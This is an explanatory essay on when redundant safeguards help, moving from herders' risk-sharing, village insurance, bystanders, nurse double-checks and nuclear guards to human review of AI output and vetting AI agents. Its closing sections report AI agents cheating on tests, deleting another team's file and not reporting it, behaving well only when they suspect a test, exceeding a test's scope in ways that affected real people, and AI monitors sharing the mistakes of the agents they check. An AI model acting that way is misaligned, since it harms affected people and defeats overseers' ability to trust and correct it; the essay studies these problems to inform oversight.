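Partners can cheat by pretending to be in need or by refusing to help when they could. Cronk and Aktipis note that cheating can be harder to detect and punish here than in a system of debts, where everyone can see that a borrower has not repaid. Having many partners protects honest people against a cheat, but it also makes punishment even weaker. A herder who refuses to help a partner may lose that partner, but probably has others, and the cattle saved by refusing are useful in the next crisis.

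Visible wealth makes both kinds of cheating harder. As Cronk and Aktipis put it, "it is difficult to hide a cow". *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* (2021) reports three experiments in which a total of 204 people in the United States played a game with need-based rules, with their resources either visible or hidden. Those with hidden resources were more likely to ask for help they did not need and to refuse requests they could have met. This held in all three experiments, one with students and two with online volunteers. But the participants were not lifelong partners with reputations to protect.

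The need to see a partner's wealth conflicts with the need for partners who live far away. A highlander can't easily count a lowlander's cattle, so the partner who is most useful in a drought may also be the hardest to check. This is an inference, but it would help explain why people insist on trust before forming such a tie. Partners may also stay honest because, as Cronk and Aktipis suggest, people often treat these relationships as sacred, which implies that cheats will face supernatural punishment.

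### What money did to hxaro

Money is much easier to hide than a cow. By 1997 the Ju/'hoansi had only half as many hxaro partners as in 1974, and by 2018 few people knew of hxaro except from stories. Gifts between distant relatives or unrelated people fell from 23% of the total to 1%. (The 1974 figures come from villages in Botswana and the 2018 figures from Namibia, but the two populations had once shared the same networks.)

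Wiessner and Huang describe several ways money discouraged sharing. A hunter who kills a large animal can't eat it all before it spoils, and so loses little by giving meat away. Cash doesn't spoil, and it is worth as much to the giver as to the receiver. People can also spend it in ways that leave them unable to help. Those with salaries or pensions often ran up debts at stores, which gave them a reason to refuse relatives who asked for money. On 67 of the 188 paydays the researchers recorded, the person paid shared none of the cash.

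Settling in villages was another cause, besides money. The Ju/'hoansi soon exhausted the wild food near their villages, so visitors could no longer feed themselves by foraging and became a greater burden on their hosts. Most Ju/'hoansi nevertheless told the researchers that they were better off than in the past.

People do not always share cash less widely than other resources. According to *Rethinking vulnerability and humanitarian assistance in the pastoral drylands*, herders in northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia said they shared cash aid widely, under the same rules as other resources, though they may have overstated their generosity. The same article cites a study of refugee camps in Uganda, where people shared cash with fewer others than they shared food.

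### Do real villages share their risks?

Simulated herders follow the rules they are given, and people describing their customs may leave out the exceptions. A stronger test is whether households can keep eating after a loss.

Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, did this with yearly data from 1975 to 1984 on about 40 households in each of three poor farming villages in southern India. If the villagers had fully insured one another, each household's consumption would have risen and fallen with the village average. Its own income would have made no further difference. In simplified form:

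household's consumption − village average = usual gap + ζ × household's income

A ζ (zeta) of 0 means the household is fully insured against swings in its own income, and a ζ of 1 means it bears every loss itself. For total income and crop profits, most of Townsend's estimates were close to zero, with a median of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.14. At the median, a household whose income fell by 1,000 rupees while its neighbors' did not would cut spending on food and clothing by only about 50 rupees. Households were less protected against changes in wages and in profits from animals or crafts, where the median was 0.11 and the maximum 0.50.

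Townsend rejected full insurance as an exact description but called it a surprisingly good benchmark. Errors in recording income can make ζ look smaller than it is, but Townsend checked for this and found it in only a few cases. In one village, the corrected ζ for total income was about 0.22, still far from 1.

The study does not show that gifts were what protected households, since they could also have stored grain, borrowed money, or sold bullocks. Townsend measured the combined result of all these methods because a family that receives no gifts may still be safe if it can get a loan. The test compares a household with its neighbors, so it does not measure protection against disasters that hit the whole village, such as a drought in which everyone may go hungry.

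Research elsewhere suggests that people rely on particular relationships more than on the village as a whole. In northwestern Namibia, Schnegg (2015), in *Reciprocity on Demand*, found that anyone may demand food from anyone else and will usually get it. But people often asked their neighbors, and food tended to flow in both directions between the same pairs, so a rule of unconditional sharing produced something close to an exchange of favors. Someone with few such ties might get much less help than the rule entitles them to.

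### Who gets left out

Protection can be very unequal. In Aurepalle, one of the three Indian villages, ζ was 0.04 for households that farmed land and 0.36 for landless laborers. A landless family that lost 1,000 rupees of income would cut consumption by about 360 rupees, compared with about 40 for a farming family. The gap was small in the other two villages, where ζ was roughly 0.11 to 0.12 for the landless and 0.09 for farmers. Landless people may have had less to offer as partners, or less to sell or pledge for a loan, but Townsend's figures don't show which.

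Freedom to choose partners makes exclusion more likely, because someone whom nobody chooses has no one to ask. Limiting the pool to unexpected needs can also exclude people who are always ill or poor, because their needs are predictable. Osotua allows help to go one way indefinitely once the bond exists, but a person in constant need may find it hard to form the bond. For some of these cases, the Maasai have a separate custom in which a clan gives livestock to a destitute family.

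Wealthy people may choose to leave risk-sharing networks. According to Anthropology News, Baird and Gray found that Maasai households that depended less on herding did less to help rebuild other people's herds and exchanged gifts less often. Among Fulani herders in Nigeria, Majekodunmi found that as some households grew rich and others stayed poor, risk pooling declined and patron-client relationships became more common. A household with large savings has less to gain from partners, but if it leaves, they lose the household best able to help them. In the simulations where herders asked their wealthiest partner first, their survival depended most on that partner.

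## When do extra safeguards make people less careful?

The earlier calculations about extra backstops assumed that everyone stays as careful as before when an institution adds one, but people often don't. They may leave it to one another to be careful, or take more risks because they feel protected. The new safeguard may also have its own faults, or displace an older one that worked.

An extra safeguard does net harm only if it makes people much less careful, which sometimes happens. If one auditor working alone catches 90% of frauds, two auditors whose misses are independent will together catch more as long as each still catches more than about 68%. Three will do so if each catches more than about 54%.

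### Leaving it to someone else

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Another speaker, actually a recording, then seemed to have a severe seizure and begged for help. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people could too.

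| Bystanders, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one bystander reported it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula for hypothetical groups, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, to the percentages in the second column. Extra bystanders did not change the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure. If all five had been as likely to act as a student who felt alone, help would have been almost certain. The larger group was slower to help. By 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of having received help from a lone bystander, but no chance of having received it from a group of five.

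Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do. The percentages are rough because only 13 students were tested at each of the smallest and largest group sizes. The students also could not see whether anyone else had already gone for help.

People in a street can usually see whether anyone else is helping. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. So extra helpers seem most likely to be wasted when they work out of sight of each other, as two clerks might when they approve the same payment on different days.

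Giving one named person the job of keeping watch can make that person much more likely to act. In Thomas Moriarty's experiment on a New York beach (1975), a researcher asked some sunbathers to watch a stranger's belongings, and another researcher then pretended to steal a radio. About 95% of those who had agreed to keep watch tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% of those who had not. The experiment was small, and it tested a promise to a stranger rather than a duty at work, where the same person may keep watch for years.

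With extra safeguards in place, people may be less careful because staying alert takes effort, as well as because they feel less duty to do so. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a formal model in which everyone on a team monitors less when a new member joins, because each can rely on the others. In that model, a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one even if extra members cost nothing.

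### Two nurses, one check

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some of the details, such as "this is 5 mg of morphine", and the second may simply confirm them.

In 2016, observers at a Sydney children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and its policy explained at length that the check had to be independent. Nurses independently checked only 1% of the doses that required it and did a primed check for 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

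Where the hospital required double-checking, it made no detectable difference to the error rate. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The count includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors were minor. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and this time cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year.

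When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, so checks may work better when someone is unsure. It's also possible that the nurses who asked were more careful in other ways.

The Sydney data include too few independent checks to show much about them. The best experimental evidence comes from a simulation in which researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking and planted errors for them to find. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. The difference is large, but the trial was small, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. A later systematic review,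 which *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites, found insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking.

More training may not be enough to make the checks independent. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, the main barriers include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse. A hospital short of staff could reserve independent checks for its most dangerous drugs, so that nurses have time to do them properly.

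Planted errors can reveal whether a check works, which a signature on a form cannot. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared an opioid in a simulated room with deliberate mistakes. They typically caught or avoided six of eight problems but carried out only one of seven double-check steps. Just 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record. The study tested how staff performed, so it doesn't show that planting errors makes them more careful afterwards.

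### Taking more risk when covered

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes the risk seem smaller. In moral hazard, a closely related problem, people take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a herder might graze cattle in a dangerous place because a partner has promised to replace any that are lost.

The space shuttle *Challenger* disaster is a well-known case of misplaced confidence in a backup. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings to keep hot gas from escaping. In 1982, NASA stopped classifying the second ring as a dependable backup, because it might not seal if the first one failed. Some managers and engineers still treated it as dependable. In January 1986, after an unusually cold night, both rings in one joint failed and seven astronauts died. The cold had stiffened both rings, so this was also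 a common-cause failure.

People do not always respond to added safety by taking more risks. In the 1970s, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars would drive more dangerously and cancel much of the benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003) later compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws. They found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

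Under the expected-loss formula, a backstop that catches 90% of failures is worth having, ignoring its cost, unless it makes people more than ten times as likely to fail. One that catches only 20% is worse than nothing if it makes failures more than 25% more likely. The most worrying safeguards are therefore those that make people feel much safer than they are. Australia's royal commission on child abuse had this concern about compulsory background checks.

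Insurers limit moral hazard with deductibles, which leave customers with part of each loss. An institution could do something similar by recording every failure that a backstop catches and holding the team that caused it responsible. A clerk whose mistakes an auditor always finds would then still have a reason to make fewer. This is an inference from insurance, and treating people too harshly might lead them to hide their mistakes.

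### Guards who become the threat

Sometimes the safeguard itself causes the accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use the case to discuss the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking. They accept both points but disagree that these make accidents in complex systems inevitable. Engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the design instead of adding redundancy.

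After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains the three ways this could happen: guards may leave the work to one another, managers may take more risks because they feel protected, and one of the new guards may be working for the enemy.

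Adding guards to a site that might employ a hostile insider is like adding engines to an aircraft. Each extra engine makes a total loss of power less likely, but makes it more likely that one engine will catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Suppose one guard in 1,000 is secretly hostile. A site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one of them, and a site with 50 has about a 4.9% chance. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), Sagan pointed out that events that are unlikely on any given day become likely over a long enough time, and that every US military service has had a serious insider.

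Organizations that select their staff carefully can find it hard to believe that those staff might be a threat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* explains that constantly praising an elite's loyalty can lead managers to assume that insiders are a problem only elsewhere. Its example is Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. After she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, her head of security advised removing Sikh bodyguards from her team, but they stayed and two of them killed her.

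Bunn (2004) gives the strongest reply to Sagan, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn accepts that guards affect one another and adds more problems to Sagan's list. Rapid hiring can mean tired guards, hurried background checks and lower pay, and interviews suggested that all of these had happened at some American plants. But Bunn argues that nobody knows how strong the harmful effects are, and that Sagan's results depend heavily on assumptions about them.

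Sagan's example of shirking starts with one guard who has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn shows what happens if each extra guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one stops the attack is:

| Guards | Lose 15 points for each extra guard | Lose 15% for each extra guard | Lose 5% for each extra guard |
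|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many sites around the world employ far more than six. Extra guards might also make each guard more likely to stay and fight. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned.

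Bunn also argues that a larger force can cope better with an insider. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 should matter much less. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, like the two-adult rule in youth organizations. In the example with 50 guards, the chance of employing at least two hostile guards is only about 0.12%, compared with 4.9% for at least one. These figures hold only if guards turn hostile independently, an assumption that failed badly in the case of Gandhi's two bodyguards.

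Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. With insiders in the model, security rose at first and then fell before it reached the target, which led officials to hire still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not make extra guards backfire, but it left the site more vulnerable to an insider. These results depend partly on the assumption that the site's capacity to supervise its guards stays the same while their number grows. An institution could avoid this limit by expanding supervision before it hires.

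There is still little evidence on how many guards are too many. Bunn suggests collecting it from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already have to undergo. These could show how guard forces of different sizes fight, but they would probably understate shirking, because the guards know when they are being tested.

### When insurance replaces neighbors

A new safety net can also weaken an old one, an effect economists call crowding out. Formal insurance may reduce mutual help because insured people need their friends less, or because their friends assume the insurer will pay.

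Suppose a family has a 10% chance each year of losing its animals to disease and a 5% chance of some other disaster, such as a death or a fire. Friends and relatives help in 80% of cases, so the family faces disaster without help in about 3% of years. It then buys insurance that pays for 95% of disease losses and nothing else. If friends and relatives keep helping as often as before, the risk of facing disaster without help falls to about 1.1%. If they all stop helping, it rises to 5.5%. The family is better off with insurance only if they still help in more than about 45% of cases.

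The evidence suggests that public support does crowd out private help, but usually only partly. Robert Jensen (2004) found that in South Africa each extra rand of state pension reduced the money that old people received from children living elsewhere by 25 to 30 cents, so pensioners kept most of the gain. In the United States, Gruber and Hungerman (2007) estimated that the New Deal reduced church spending on charity by about 30% in the 1930s, but that this drop offset only about 3% of the government's spending.

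Takahashi, Barrett and Ikegami (2019) found no evidence that drought insurance made herders in southern Ethiopia less willing to help one another. One possible reason is that drought hits everyone at once, so neighbors' help could not have replaced the insurance. To preserve mutual help, an institution might therefore insure against such shared disasters and leave smaller misfortunes to the existing network.

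Attanasio and Ríos-Rull (2000) showed in a theoretical model that even public insurance against shared disasters can weaken private help within a network when nobody can enforce promises. Insurance makes life outside the network more bearable, so a member who is asked for help has less to lose by refusing and leaving. Most of these findings concern money, so we can learn little from them about help that is harder to buy, such as a grandmother's willingness to bring up an orphan.

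### People who review AI output

Institutions often rely on a person to check what an AI system produces. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between two results of this bias, which are following bad advice and missing problems the system did not flag. Most of the recent experiments measure whether people follow bad advice.

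In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give a confident wrong answer about half the time. In the first experiment, the 359 participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles where it was available. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

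That figure overstates the harm, because many people find the wrong answers tempting even without the chatbot. Participants without it solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence in answers from 65% to 77%, even though half its advice was wrong.

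How often people accept wrong output depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The reviewers accepted about 18% of figures with errors such as swapped digits and about 23% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They accepted 69% when spotting the error required understanding emissions reporting rules. If two such reviewers worked independently, both would miss nearly half of the errors of this last kind.

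Experts can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

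Other research is more reassuring. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy made their own judgment before they saw the AI's. They switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and more often rejected good advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, which found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot's assessments. Their notes looked much the same whether or not they had received the chatbot's report, but this does not show that they would have noticed a serious mistake in the report.

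Deciding before seeing an AI's answer is like a nurse's independent check. *Trusting the Tool* cites experimental evidence that this reduces over-reliance on the AI, though *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people prefer systems that demand little effort. An AI's explanations are a less dependable safeguard. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people in one experiment more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. They seem to help mainly when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task.

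A little extra work can discourage reviewers from flagging errors. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and these participants rejected fewer wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. If missed errors are the main concern, an institution could let reviewers flag a problem with one click and have someone else fix it. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

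A bonus alone, paid to the most accurate tenth of reviewers, had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received a small bonus for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. PsyPost reports that they rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. The design does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and even the participants who received both followed most of the wrong advice.

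Feedback may also determine whether planted errors keep reviewers alert. Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three wrong figures at the start and the other half three correct ones. Both groups later caught about the same number of errors, perhaps because nobody told the first group that its three figures were wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known mistakes in reviewers' training. It also recommends ensuring that overriding the system does not harm a reviewer's career, since a reviewer whose manager counts only completed cases has a reason to approve everything.

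Planted errors help measure how often reviewers miss mistakes, even if they don't improve attention. With fifty of them, an institution could estimate a reviewer's miss rate to within about 13 percentage points if the true rate were 30%. The planted errors would have to resemble the mistakes the institution fears, because a reviewer who always catches swapped digits may still miss a payment that breaks a rule. The institution should also mix them with correct output and count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

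The AI in these experiments was also wrong in at least 30% of the cases that counted, far more often than most institutions would tolerate. A reviewer who sees one real mistake in 1,000 payments has much less reason to keep looking. Planting 20 false payments in every 1,000 and promptly telling the reviewer about any they missed would make looking worthwhile more often, though none of these experiments tested that at such low error rates.

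## Can AI agents be vetted, or checked by other AI agents, well enough?

Human reviewers miss many of the mistakes that AI systems make, so an institution may want to rely less on human review. It could choose an AI agent that rarely goes wrong, or have a second AI system check the first one's work. Testers can give an AI agent far more test cases than they could give a job applicant, such as thousands of invented payments before it handles real ones. But a good result is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. AI checkers also tend to miss the same mistakes as each other.

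### How developers and outsiders test a model

Most current agents run on a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text. Developers test each model before release and usually publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers what the model can do in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and has a section on deception.

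Outside testers depend on what the developer gives them. METR (2026), an evaluation group, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR used the model through a programming interface and received some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR later published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. Developers sometimes skip an outside test. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute, a government research body.

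METR tested agents' ability, but a capable agent may still be dishonest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to testing honesty by putting agents through 25 scenarios and reporting the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

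The table gives Gray Swan's results for six of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
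| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so vetting is worth doing. But a rate of 0.8% would still mean 80 cases of cheating in 10,000 tasks if ordinary work offered as many opportunities to cheat as the scenarios do, and nobody knows whether it does.

A developer's reputation may not be much help either. In July 2026 AISI reported that five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit it when asked. The share of runs with an attempt to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models, but an OpenAI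 model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's later tests. The tasks were different, so the order may reflect the tests as much as the models. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its detection method may have missed some cheating.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test might behave well during it, as a job applicant usually does at an interview. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

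A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this suspicion on behavior with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarizes the results. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

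Suppose, as a worst case, that an AI agent does something harmful in 10% of the tasks it believes are real, and never does so when it suspects a test. A tester gives it 200 tasks, and it suspects a test in 96% of them. It then has a 43% chance of getting through the other eight, and so all 200, without doing harm. On average, the tester would measure a harm rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 10%. If the agent never suspected a test, its chance of getting through all 200 tasks without doing harm would be less than one in a billion.

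Real models may be nowhere near this bad, but test results alone cannot settle the question. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

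A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested and concludes that nobody will really get hurt. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

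AISI's researchers then studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An institution therefore can't vet an agent just by asking what it would do. The researchers found similar problems in models from other developers. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is a simulation.

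### What changes after the test

A test applies to one version of a model under particular conditions. In the October 2026 study of checks on agents' actions, Yang recorded which model answered every request. Yang had asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model's name in the log showed the change. An institution in this position would have been relying on a model it had not vetted.

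The model's version can matter a great deal, and newer versions are not always better. As judges of other agents' actions, Claude Sonnet 5 let through 95 of 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 let through 21. But Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms about 76 of 379 harmless actions. In an earlier collection under different conditions, a judge that the operator had recorded as the same version raised only 6 false alarms. A vetting result may therefore not hold if the institution changes how it sets up the model.

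The work can change too, which can make checks less reliable. Yang also tested a set of fixed rules for spotting dangerous actions. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections of examples that their developers had used to improve the rules, but 53% in a third collection covering unfamiliar kinds of work, such as cloud computing.

### Many copies, one judgment

In the earlier screening example, about 1.2% of the people who passed were unreliable, and an institution relying on 100 of them had a 69% chance of including at least one unreliable person. Suppose the institution instead runs 100 copies of one AI model that passed an equally good screening. The chance of having any unreliable agents falls to about 1.2%, but if one copy is unreliable, all 100 are. The expected number of unreliable people or agents is about 1.2 in both cases.

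The institution has made only one judgment about whom to trust, however many copies it runs. A reserve big enough for one failure would be enough about 99% of the time for the copies, compared with 68% for the 100 people. In the remaining 1%, the institution would face 100 failures rather than two or three.

Real copies are not quite so alike. Gray Swan's rates are shares of runs, so a model that cheats in one run may behave well in the next, and copies with different tasks will have different opportunities to cheat. But varying the settings may not make copies much less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which changing the wording of the instructions, or the settings that control randomness, did not solve the problem of one model giving similar answers.

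### Do different models make the same mistakes?

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists testing before release as one part of overseeing AI, alongside monitoring a system in use and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI says that one advanced AI agent is typically used to monitor another, by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

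Monitoring of this kind works best if the monitor's mistakes differ from the agent's. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Agreement on these questions is more informative than overall agreement, since two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On another set of 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%.

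Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so the results don't show that the models inherited their mistakes from a common source. But a shared mistake gets past a checker whatever its cause. Suppose an agent gets 200 questions wrong, and a checking model that answers the same questions itself would get half of those wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the checker will approve 60 of the 200 errors. At 33%, it would approve 33.

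Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer or family, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it couldn't recognize correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. An institution that uses a cheap model to check a better one may therefore get false alarms as well as missed errors.

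More accurate models made more similar mistakes. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers more often than an average pair did, by about 13.5 percentage points on the 14,042 questions and about 5 points on the other set.

Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. Kim and colleagues report that Goel's team also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) reports that Goel's team thinks the trend undermines using models to oversee other models. Ghanem also cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognize and favor their own writing.

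Even with this trend, better models can make fewer mistakes together, but a second model can catch a smaller fraction of the first one's errors. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, and independently, both will be wrong on 9%, and the second can catch 70% of the first one's errors. If two better models are each wrong on 5% of questions and share half of their errors, both will be wrong on only 2.5%, but the second can catch only 50% of the first one's errors.

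The benchmarks may explain part of the trend. If some of the official answers are wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and the benchmark will count this as a shared mistake. The models in these studies also date from 2025 or earlier, so applying the trend to the much stronger models of late 2026 is an extrapolation, though the trend gives little reason to expect their errors to be less alike.

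When AI models judge alike, the same error can affect many institutions at once. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But a good applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on another firm's model to rank them higher.

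### Programs that fail together

Shared mistakes are easier to study in software, because researchers can compare every output with that of a reference program. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities wrote programs for the same job without communicating. Each program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed 200 tests, the researchers ran them on a million random cases. The programs' failures were not independent, and a later analysis traced most of the shared ones to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

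In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. On the million cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. The other 21 produced the excess of coincident failures described earlier.

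Many of the AI-written programs made the same geometric mistake. When checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a certain size, they used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle they used is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. An ambiguous passage about angles in the instructions caused further failures, and clearer instructions might have prevented those with less effort than adding more programs.

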